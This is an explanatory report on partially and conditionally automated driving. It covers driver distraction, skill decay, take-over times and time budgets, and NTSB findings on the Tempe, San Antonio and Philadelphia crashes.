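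In surveys, the Utah participants said they became more comfortable letting their minds wander as they got to know the system. Yet their stated trust in automation did not influence how they rated the system or their experience with it. Trust could plausibly explain what drivers do over several weeks, but researchers often infer trust from that same behaviour.

### Why the road studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers measure, since a driver can be wide awake, with a normal heart rate, and still be looking at a screen. Strayer and colleagues cite several road studies that found no clear effect of partial automation on brain activity, heart rate or mind wandering. Morando and colleagues, whose work Jalal Eddine and colleagues summarise, recorded where drivers looked. They found that drivers looked at the road 76% of the time in manual driving but 64% with automation,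 a drop of about seven seconds per minute.

Test conditions also matter. During the Utah tests, a researcher sat in the car and the driver had to respond to a vibration every few seconds. Both would tend to keep a person alert, and few drivers would eat breakfast or read messages in front of a researcher. The IIHS volunteers were on camera but drove as they would in their own cars. Many of the studies that found little effect also tested people new to the technology, and the novelty may have held their attention. Drivers in IIHS groups A and B were careful at first too.

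Drivers also choose when to switch automation on. If they use it mainly on quiet stretches, where they would be more easily distracted anyway, some of the distraction that a simple comparison attributes to automation will be due to the road. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety says the Utah study used several control conditions to account for differences in roads, weather and traffic. The IIHS analysis compared driving on the same type of road but did not adjust for traffic or weather, so it may overstate the effect of automation.

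The cars differed too. The Utah study combined five models with different systems and had too few drivers to compare them. The IIHS trial used one model, but its software changed twice. Drivers have more time for other things when a system needs less correcting, so results from one version may not apply to the next.

Despite these differences, both studies link inattention to motorway driving. In Utah, the drop in attention to automated driving appeared on the straight interstate after weeks of practice, and in Boston, the most distracted group was the one that drove most on motorways. According to Volvo's manual, Pilot Assist is designed mainly for relaxed driving on long motorway trips in steady traffic. Drivers are therefore most likely to stop watching in the conditions the carmaker designed the system for.

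## Do drivers lose skill when the car does the driving?

A driver who is watching the road must also be able to act on what they see. Judging a gap in traffic or braking hard on a wet road takes skill, and people keep skills by using them. A driver whose car does most of the steering and braking gets less practice.

Bainbridge's 1983 paper on industrial plants argued that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the plant behaves is also harder to recall if the operator seldom needs it. Yet the operator has to step in only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the operators of her day had learned to run their plants by hand, but that later generations would not have that experience.

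Her argument covers three problems for drivers. Someone with 20 years' experience may get rusty after leaving motorway driving to the car. A new driver who has always had automation may never acquire some skills. Someone who drives well by hand may have no practice at taking over from a failing system, which means noticing the failure, working out what the car is doing and acting within seconds.

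### Do experienced drivers get rusty?

*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 103 users of Tesla's partial automation. On average, they had used Autopilot for a little over two years. Nineteen described experiences that the researchers classed as skill degradation. One said they would feel very uncomfortable taking a long road trip without Autopilot. Another said that driving a friend's ordinary car was so frightening that they could not look away from the road.

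The drivers quoted on this subject described discomfort rather than mistakes, and discomfort can have causes other than lost skill. The person in the friend's car was, if anything, watching the road as a driver should. A third driver, used to a Tesla, felt out of control when coasting downhill in a traditional car, because a Tesla's electric motor slows the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator. That slowing is a feature of electric cars, not of Autopilot.

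The figure of 19 is also hard to interpret. Nordhoff and colleagues analysed no questions about manual skill, so the figure includes only people who raised the subject themselves. The interviewees were mostly enthusiasts, and 91% were men.

*Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) reports telephone interviews with 60 Australian drivers about a wider range of aids, including cameras, warnings and adaptive cruise control. Reports of lost skill were mostly about parking. One man said his wife could no longer reverse-park properly when a garage lent her a car without a camera.

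Other drivers said their habits had changed. Some had stopped looking over their shoulder because they trusted the blind-spot warning, and some rarely checked the speedometer because an alarm would sound if they drove too fast. One participant said that even in a car without blind-spot warnings, they took the lack of a signal to mean that nothing was there. This driver still knows how to look over a shoulder, but not looking is as dangerous as being unable to. Some participants also developed a safer habit, keeping a larger gap to the car in front to avoid setting off the collision warning.

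Interviews can overstate skill loss, because people may feel less capable than they are, but interviews can also miss it. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) that experts who work with an AI assistant may not notice their skills fading, because they are still doing the job and getting good results. A driver who arrives safely every day with lane-keeping switched on could be misled in the same way.

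The measurements closest to testing skill loss are mixed. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 2019 study by Miller and Boyle, in which drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after they returned to manual driving. In the Utah study, drivers responded no more slowly in manual driving after their weeks with partial automation. But that test measured spare attention, not steering or braking, and a few weeks of use cannot show the effects of several years.

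A better test would measure people's steering, braking and hazard detection before and after a long period with automation, and compare them with similar drivers who had not used it. It would also have to allow for any temporary effect of switching back to manual driving. *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) cites a brain-scanning study which suggests that people coordinate eye and hand less efficiently just after taking over than after a long period of manual driving. Researchers who tested drivers only in those first moments could mistake this for a lasting loss of skill.

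### What airline pilots lose

Researchers have studied the effects of automation on skill for longer in aviation than in driving. In an experiment that Macnamara and colleagues summarise, Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand but had then spent most of their careers using a high level of automation. The pilots were rusty at scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft manually, but they had largely kept these skills. Their cognitive skills had declined much more. They lost track of the aircraft's position and of what they had to do next, and they had trouble recognising and handling instrument failures.

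This fits broader research on skill decay, in which people who stop practising lose mentally demanding skills faster than mainly physical ones. But Haslbeck and Hoermann reported in 2016 that automation also erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills (cited in Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios). If drivers follow the same pattern as Casner's pilots, after years of automation they will still be able to steer but will be worse at anticipating trouble, such as a lorry about to pull out.

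Air France flight 447, the best-known accident in this debate, crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The automation had handed control to the crew after faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft then stalled. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* (Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues, 2022) presents the crash as a case of skill degradation. But the passage it quotes from the accident report lists the absence of any training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause. The crash is therefore at least as much an example of missing training as of fading skill, because pilots cannot lose a skill they never learned.

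Aviation bodies now advise pilots to fly by hand regularly. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, warns in guidelines quoted by Veitch and colleagues that continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover an aircraft quickly.

Skill loss is a worse problem in cars than in aircraft in some ways and a milder one in others. Airline pilots go through formal training and repeated checks, whereas most drivers pass one test and never take another. Drivers also have far less time to deal with a failure. But someone who uses partial automation only on motorways still steers and brakes by hand in town, and so misses practice only at motorway speeds. Few drivers ever practised an emergency swerve at 110 km/h even without automation, so automation does not take that practice away from most of them.

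### Drivers who never learned without it

One of the Australian interviewees thought driver-assistance systems would be bad for new drivers, who need to learn what to do without them. Macnamara and colleagues explain that a learner with assistance may perform better than one without it but learn less, and that this shows only once the assistance is gone. For example, a new driver with blind-spot warnings might make fewer bad lane changes than a friend without them, but more when the sensor fails.

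This is an argument, not a finding about drivers. Macnamara and colleagues were writing mainly about radiologists and surgeons, and they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

Take-over studies provide indirect support. In the research that Schnebelen and colleagues review, experienced drivers take over about as quickly as novices but consistently do it better. Drivers who have missed years of manual practice may therefore intervene less well, even if they react just as fast. But the review also counts familiarity with driver-assistance systems as experience, and a new driver who has always had automation would have plenty of that. To find out how learning with automation affects skill, researchers would have to follow new drivers with and without these systems for several years.

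### Practice at taking over

The more reliable a system is, the less practice its driver gets at taking over. Someone who drives 15,000 km a year with a system that makes a dangerous mistake every 50,000 km would have to step in about once every three years.

At the other extreme, one person Nordhoff and colleagues interviewed in 2022 counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip with FSD Beta, Tesla's unfinished system for city streets. Thirty-one interviewees said they were more ready to take over with FSD Beta than with Autopilot, and some described gripping the wheel or keeping a foot over a pedal. The less reliable system kept them in practice, but it was also tiring. Twenty-five interviewees said it added to their workload, and 19 said it made driving more stressful.

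Practice seems to help. Schnebelen and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of others). In one, people regained control faster if they had taken over before. In the other, people with take-over training performed better. Schnebelen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which hands-on training made drivers quicker but did not improve where they looked. Drivers may therefore learn to take the wheel sooner without getting better at understanding the situation.

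Schnebelen and colleagues then ran their own experiment to find out which drivers take over successfully. The 118 participants, aged 20 to 60, read text on a side screen for about six minutes while a simulated Level 3 car drove them at 110 km/h. The car ahead then changed lanes, revealing a stationary vehicle eight seconds away, and the automated car issued a take-over request. Two faster cars were approaching in the left-hand lane, and the first entered the driver's blind spot three seconds later. The driver could pull out between them, slow down and pull out behind them, or brake to a stop. The researchers counted any take-over without a collision as a success.

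Their best statistical model predicted the result with 70.79% accuracy. The strongest predictor of success was spatial working memory, the ability to hold locations in mind for a short time, which probably helped drivers remember where the fast cars were. The next strongest were skill at following a moving target by hand and the number of kilometres driven each year. People who scored well on tests of self-restraint, such as stopping an action on a signal, crashed more often. Schnebelen and colleagues suggest that these people may have concentrated so hard on the reading that they were slow to switch to driving.

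An accuracy of 70.79% is modest. In the earlier study that supplied the scenario, 59% of drivers crashed, so predicting a crash for every driver would have been 59% accurate. The researchers also excluded five people because of technical problems or improper take-overs, such as losing control or not responding. These exclusions may have removed some of the worst performances.

The link with mileage fits Bainbridge's argument that recent practice matters. But the measure was total distance, which does not separate manual from automated driving, so someone who covers 30,000 km a year mostly on Autopilot might not have the same advantage.

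### Training and licence tests

Bainbridge suggested that operators should run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or, if that is not possible, practise on a simulator. Drivers can likewise switch the automation off now and then. This should help them keep their manual skill, but it gives them no practice at dealing with a failing system, and such practice would be dangerous on a public road.

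Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, compared three ways of teaching people about adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. They divided 36 middle-aged and older drivers who had never used either system into groups of 12. One group read extracts from owner's manuals, another studied a short illustrated guide on a tablet, and the third practised in a simulator on eight situations in which the systems may fail, including a motorcycle ahead, fog, faded lane markings and a stationary vehicle. The stationary-vehicle scenario resembles the limit that the manual for Ford's Mach-E did not specifically mention.

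The manual, tablet and simulator groups all learned a lot. Multiple-choice scores in the manual group rose by about 49 percentage points straight after training and were still 46 points above their starting level after a road test about a week later. The tablet group at first gained 18 points more than the manual group, but its lead was no longer statistically significant after the road test. The tablet and simulator groups did not differ significantly on any measure, although groups of 12 are too small to rule out a real difference.

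On the road, the tablet group switched the two systems on about 1.4 times as often as the manual group. Zhang and colleagues describe this as safer use, but drivers may switch a system on often because they understand it or because they keep having to switch it back on. The study shows that a short guide can teach people a system's limits. It did not measure how well anyone took over in an emergency, so it doesn't show whether they will act in time when the car reaches one of those limits. The knowledge may also fade. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Beggiato and colleagues, in which drivers tended to forget limits they never encountered.

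Licensing authorities could also test these skills. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, studied eight people who train driving examiners in the Netherlands. Each sat in the back of a car in real traffic jams, with a dummy steering wheel and a screen showing the road ahead, while a hidden driver imitated a Level 3 system. The participants said aloud what they were thinking, and they took control 43 times without any request from the car, often to avoid holding up other traffic.

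A language model sorted their comments into themes, and the researchers checked the quotations against the recordings. From these themes, Bazilinskyy and colleagues propose that an examiner should assess whether a candidate:

- checks the mirrors, the blind spots and the road ahead after a take-over request;
- looks for the reason for the request;
- takes over unprompted when the system is disrupting traffic;
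- confirms whether the car is in manual or automated mode, and can work the controls.

These criteria describe what eight experts did, and nobody has yet shown that candidates who meet them crash less. The experts also kept watching the road while the system was on, although Level 3 allows a driver to look away. One attributed this to professional habit. An examiner who penalized candidates for not watching would be applying the standard for partial automation.

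A Dutch driving test lasts about 30 minutes, which leaves time for at most a few brief periods of automated driving. Bazilinskyy and colleagues concede that this is too short to show whether a candidate can stay attentive on a long, monotonous drive, and suggest that driving lessons may have to cover this skill instead.

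## How quickly and how well can drivers take back control?

Even an attentive, skilled driver can need several seconds to take over. Suppose a Level 3 car is driving at 100 km/h on a motorway while its driver reads messages on a phone. A lorry has shed its load in the lane ahead, and the car issues a take-over request. The driver's chance of avoiding the load depends on how much time is left and what the driver does in that time.

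### From the warning to steady driving

The driver has to notice the request, look at the road, understand the situation, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and act. They then have to stabilise the car by checking whether the action worked and correcting it, perhaps by straightening the wheel or easing off the brake.

These steps overlap. In *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs*, McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues group them into physical, visual and cognitive processes that all start with the request. Any of the three can take the longest. A driver who is eating, for example, may decide what to do before finding somewhere to put the food.

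Usually, though, drivers can have their hands ready well before they understand the situation. Reaching for the wheel is much the same movement whatever lies ahead, but understanding the scene requires looking at several places and judging how fast other vehicles are moving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A sensor in the steering wheel could therefore detect both hands before the driver has seen the car in the next lane.

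Researchers also disagree about when a take-over is complete. Some stop timing when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for a deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Passing either threshold doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation, since a startled driver who jerks the wheel can also turn it more than 2 degrees.

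### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average take-over times, each for one group of drivers in one test condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, but they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

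The standard deviation of the 520 averages was 1.45 seconds. It measures how much those averages differ from each other, so nobody can use it to work out how many individual drivers need more than, say, five seconds.

The researchers analysed the data in three ways. They first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand. These comparisons are good evidence of cause because the rest of the experiment stays the same, but each drew on only 4 to 17 studies. They then looked for patterns across all 520 averages, which used more data but mixed experiments that differed in many ways. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant.

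The table shows how many seconds each factor added to or cut from take-over time. The last two columns are differences between figures that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Factor | Within the same experiment | Across all experiments | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time available (less urgency) | +1.35 | +1.70 | +1.28 |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 | +1.07 | +0.56 |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 | +0.26 | +0.43 |
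| Task that needs the eyes | +0.29 (hands free) | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| Warning with sound | −1.41 (compared with visual only) | +0.47 | −0.51 |
| Second take-over instead of first | −1.00 | not tested | not tested |

Holding a phone delays the driver's takeover in all three analyses. The driver has to put the phone down and move an arm to the wheel, which can take longer than perceiving and processing the request to take over.

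The results for sound show why one method was not enough. Within individual experiments, drivers responded faster to a sound than to a visual signal alone, but across all experiments, take-overs with a sound were slower. This is probably because researchers used sound more often when simulating Level 3 cars, whose drivers tended to have more time and other things to do. The model accounts for such differences and again shows faster take-overs with sound. According to the paper's abstract, all three methods support the findings on warnings and earlier practice, but only two show a benefit from sound, and only the first tested practice.

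Vibration helped about as much as sound within experiments, although both comparisons rest on five studies or fewer. NHTSA likewise found that the most effective requests in a Level 3 experiment included non-visual signals. More detailed warnings may speed up responses only slightly. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* (Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory test with driving videos, people pressed the correct button 43 milliseconds sooner when the cue indicated which action was coming. A car going 100 km/h travels 1.2 metres in that time. The advantage shrank when another task interrupted them after the cue.

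Age had no consistent effect on take-over time, even between people around 20 and people around 70, possibly because take-over time depends on motivation as well as ability. Many drivers who have 15 seconds check the mirrors and adjust their position before they intervene. Drivers therefore take longer when they have more time, and a slow take-over may reflect care rather than lower ability.

### How far does the car travel?

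At 100 km/h, a car covers 27.8 metres a second, so it travels about 76 metres during a take-over of 2.72 seconds. If the driver then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 55 metres to stop (27.8² / (2 × 7)), for a total of 131 metres.

A driver who takes twice as long, 5.44 seconds, travels 151 metres before braking and needs 206 metres in all.

If the lorry's load is 131 metres ahead at the moment of the request, the first driver stops just in front of it. The second driver's car hits it at 100 km/h after 4.7 seconds, about 0.7 seconds before the driver would have started to brake.

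This calculation assumes that the car keeps its speed until the driver acts, although a Level 3 car may slow down by itself. It also assumes that the driver brakes fully as soon as the reaction time ends. This is optimistic, because researchers usually stop measuring reaction time when the pedal has moved only a tenth of the way.

If a carmaker allowed only enough distance for the mean take-over time, slower drivers would not have enough. Response times have a long tail, meaning that a few people take far longer than most. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review, older drivers in dense traffic took 3.41 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.39 seconds between individuals. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times, about one driver in 20 would need more than 6 seconds and one in 100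 would need almost 8, which is longer than the 7 seconds the experiment allowed.

Published mean take-over times may also be too low, because a driver who never reacts has no take-over time and is left out of the average. Zhang and colleagues warn that the slowest drivers determine the risk of a crash, and that their meta-analysis is unsuitable for deciding how much time is safe.

### How much time should a car give?

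The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Many experiments use seven seconds, but there is little reason to consider that safe. Gold and colleagues, whose 2013 study helped establish the figure, found that drivers given seven seconds still had low situation awareness.

Liang and colleagues list 11 studies that recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget the researchers tested, so these studies can't show whether drivers would have done better with even more time.

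Liang and colleagues propose a time budget that varies with the driver and situation instead of one fixed figure. It adds the take-over time the system predicts to a buffer for carrying out the manoeuvre and allowing for prediction errors. In the listed studies for which they could calculate both, the average take-over time was 2.65 seconds and the average buffer was 6 seconds, so most of the recommended time comes after the driver's first input. Another study they describe tested buffers of three to six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the researchers' chosen limit.

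A time budget can also be too long. If the car requests a takeover before the driver can see a reason for it, the driver may think the request is a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues draw a curve in which outcomes improve as the budget grows and then slowly get worse. The worse outcomes include inconvenience as well as danger, and nobody has yet measured the curve's shape.

The car also has to detect the problem early and, before making the request, predict the driver's take-over time from data such as where the driver is looking and whether their hands are free. Liang's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), limits adaptive budgets to take-overs that the car can plan, such as those before roadworks, severe weather or the end of a motorway section. When an obstacle suddenly enters the lane, there is no such budget and the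 car needs an automated response.

### How much time do cars give?

Mercedes-Benz gives drivers ten seconds to take over, according to Liang. A car travelling at a steady 100 km/h would cover 278 metres in that time, which is enough distance for even the slower driver in the example to stop.

Partial automation can give drivers no warning that they need to take over. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, tested two Level 2 cars from different manufacturers on a closed track in Chengdu, China. Two experienced drivers took them round bends at 60 to 120 km/h and towards stationary obstacles at 60 or 100 km/h. Neither car asked the driver to take over in any of the tests. On the tighter bend, with a radius of 250 metres, both cars left their lane at 120 km/h. One also left its lane on that bend at 90 km/h and on a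 gentler bend at 120 km/h.

The only warnings on the bends were lane-departure alerts, which came between 0.42 and 0.79 seconds before the car left the lane. One car's alerts came 0.56 seconds ahead on average, and the other car gave a single alert 0.47 seconds ahead. Both times are shorter than the shortest of the 520 averages in the meta-analysis. At 120 km/h, a car covers about 17 metres in half a second. The lane-keeping functions also switched off as soon as the alert came, so the driver lost the steering assistance while the car was drifting out of the lane.

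The obstacle tests produced some silent failures. At 60 km/h, one car stopped for a stationary vehicle, while the other neither braked nor gave a warning. Neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. Both recognised a pedestrian standing along the road and sounded a warning, but they did not slow down.

Li and colleagues conclude that drivers need at least 4.12 seconds to take over braking and acceleration, but that figure is much less reliable than it looks. They added the 2.72-second mean from the meta-analysis to 1.40 seconds, the average time left before impact when their own drivers intervened for obstacles that the cars had missed. The 2.72-second mean isn't a minimum, and the 1.40 seconds depends on the test rules, which required drivers to wait until a collision was no more than two seconds away. The warning times measured on bends don't depend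 on this sum.

### Do simulator times apply on the road?

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* that researchers prefer simulators because they can stage risky situations that would be impossible to test on a road.

Drivers could react more slowly or more quickly in a simulator than on the road. Nobody can get hurt in one, so they may feel less pressure to act. But volunteers expect something to happen, and they often face several take-overs in one session. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in more than one condition, and drivers responded about a second faster the second time. An ordinary driver might go months before facing a first real emergency.

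Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four companies reported from road tests of automated vehicles in California. This is less than half the figure from the meta-analysis, but the people in those cars were safety drivers, so the difference may come from their training and attention rather than from the simulator.

Zhang and colleagues think that simulator studies may correctly show what makes drivers slower or faster to take back control, even if the number of seconds is wrong. We can reasonably conclude from these studies that a driver should not hold a phone when an urgent request to take over is possible. But a carmaker can't safely take a time budget from them without testing it on the road.

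### When a fast response is a bad one

Suppose two drivers, again travelling at 100 km/h, get a take-over request seven seconds before they would reach a stationary obstacle, while a faster car is coming up from behind in the next lane. The first swerves after 1.5 seconds without checking the mirror and hits that car. The second looks around, starts braking after 3 seconds and stops about 56 metres short of the obstacle. A study that recorded only take-over time would rate the first driver twice as good.

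Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with a short time budget or a high mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Drivers also often respond quickly in urgent situations, where a violent manoeuvre may be the only option left, so a low average response time can be a sign that the test scenario was dangerous.

The quality of a take-over is harder to measure than its speed. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators in the literature, including collisions, sideways acceleration, heart rate and the driver's rating of comfort, but no agreed standard for combining them. Some indicators conflict. For example, the smallest time to collision during a take-over shows how close the car came to a crash, so a larger value suggests a safer take-over. But a driver can increase it by braking abruptly, which is uncomfortable for the people in the car.

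More factors seem to affect the quality of a take-over than its speed. In the review by McDonald and colleagues, the time budget, earlier take-overs, handheld tasks and silent failures significantly affected take-over time. They also affected how well drivers controlled the car afterwards, as did the type of warning, the driving environment, hands-free tasks, the level of automation, trust, fatigue and alcohol. For example, a warning that points towards the hazard did not make drivers faster in the meta-analysis, but it might still help them choose the right manoeuvre.

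Silent failures are especially hard to judge by response time alone. Because the car doesn't ask the driver to take over, researchers have to measure from the moment they think the driver could first have noticed the problem. That moment is easy to identify when a car ahead brakes, but not when the automated car slowly drifts. Average response times also leave out drivers who never notice the failure, so they may look best in the most dangerous situations.

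### Drivers who wake up to a take-over request

The difference between how quickly and how well drivers take back control is even clearer after sleep. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025) let 24 people nap in a simulator while an automated car drove them. The participants came in the evening after a short night's sleep and had 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep in a reclined seat. The car then raised the seat, sounded a tone and prompted them to take over within 30 seconds by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The road was straight and empty.

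They took 16.4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.4 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car would travel about 456 metres in that time. The average may include drives in which the person was already awake, so it could understate the delay after sleep.

People who woke from light sleep took significantly longer to press the button than those who were already awake. After deeper sleep, the delay was not statistically significant, but those drivers made more errors once they were driving, which take-over times do not measure.

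Brain and heart measurements suggest why. Drivers who had woken from deeper sleep still showed more of the slow brain waves typical of sleep while they were taking over. In the first 30 seconds of manual driving, their heart rates were about 9.5 beats per minute higher than those of drivers who had been awake. Tomzig and colleagues suspect that the faster heart rate came from the stress of having to act at once with a brain that was still partly asleep. They advise against waking people from deeper sleep to drive and, if it happens, recommend giving them time to recover before they take control.

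## How do software and human failures combine in crashes?

Most drivers in take-over experiments got a warning and several seconds to respond, but the people at the wheel in three fatal crashes in Tempe, San Antonio and Philadelphia had far less help. Each design relied on them to notice the danger without being prompted. In Tempe, an alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit a pedestrian. In Philadelphia, the software requested a collision warning during the last 0.2 seconds. The surviving records from San Antonio contain no collision warning.

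### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own ADS was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona. It was travelling at about 45 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's log and cameras to set out the last seconds before the crash.

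| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
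| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and starts a one-second delay | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

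The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The safety driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path using the object's earlier positions and a goal that depended on its class. Each change of class cleared her tracking history, leaving a single position, which gives no speed or direction, so the software usually treated her as stationary. When she stayed classified as a vehicle or bicycle a little longer, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the Volvo's. Both predictions placed her outside the Volvo's path while she was walking into it.

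Correctly labeling a pedestrian might not have been enough for Uber's software to predict a crossing. The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could forecast a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The car had room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before the crash, it was about 74 metres from the point of impact. A rough calculation gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres, even with the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly the software could brake.

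The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the software detected an emergency. Stopping from 43 mph at Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres. The police estimated that the Volvo could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have cut the stopping distance to about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up pressure, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at much less than 39 mph.

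The software did not brake hard, because Uber had built in the one-second delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the safety driver was expected to take over if necessary. No alert sounded when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable impact less severe.

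The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have helped, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which makes the result less certain. The real car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the factory system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian.

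### The safety driver and her employer

The safety driver was streaming a television show, according to her phone records. She told investigators that she had been attending to Uber's tablet, which displayed the route, but according to its data she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash. She was looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest downward look lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred without incident on the same street during the first lap.

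NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. The crash looks almost unavoidable in the dashcam video because Herzberg appears only about two seconds before the impact. But when the investigators visited the site at the same time of night, they found that visibility was much better than the video suggests.

Uber required its safety drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. It could check this on recordings, but the NTSB found that it rarely did. This driver had completed the route 73 times in automated mode without a reprimand, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The second person could have watched the road when the first did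 not. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the job would be.

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification changed, and made Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The distances in the log are consistent with this claim.

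### San Antonio, February 2024

The Ford driver in San Antonio was also looking at a screen, but his car had a camera that was supposed to detect this. He had a clear line of sight to the stationary Honda for about 1,300 feet (400 metres), or 12 seconds at his speed of about 75 mph.

The driver monitoring system alerted him 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. Each alert meant he had looked away for at least five continuous seconds. During the last five seconds, he glanced at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station, for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. The NTSB reports that his three glances at the road totalled at most 0.4 seconds, although its analysis also gives a figure of about one second. The last of these glances, just before impact, lasted 0.2 seconds.

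Throughout those five seconds, the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford had defined distraction as looking away continuously for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look at the screen almost all the time without triggering another alert.

He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. The NTSB found that he knew the system well, having bought the car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. Another driver, who was controlling her speed herself, had come up behind the same Honda shortly before and changed lanes in time.

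The NTSB could not determine why the Honda had stopped. Alcohol may have been the reason, since the driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment.

### Philadelphia, March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 72 mph through a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Mach-E swerved around them. The Mach-E hit the Elantra, and the drivers of both stationary cars died.

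| Seconds before impact | Ford's systems | Ford driver |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Alert the driver to look at the road | Has been looking away |
| 23 | Register her eyes as on the road | Looks forward |
| 2.0 to 1.8 | Track a moving vehicle, probably the Genesis | Faces forward, apparently holding a phone |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | Track no vehicle ahead | Gaze registered as on the windscreen |
| 0.4 | Detect a stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 | Gaze registered as on the windscreen |
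| 0.2 to 0 | Request a collision warning | Does not brake or steer |

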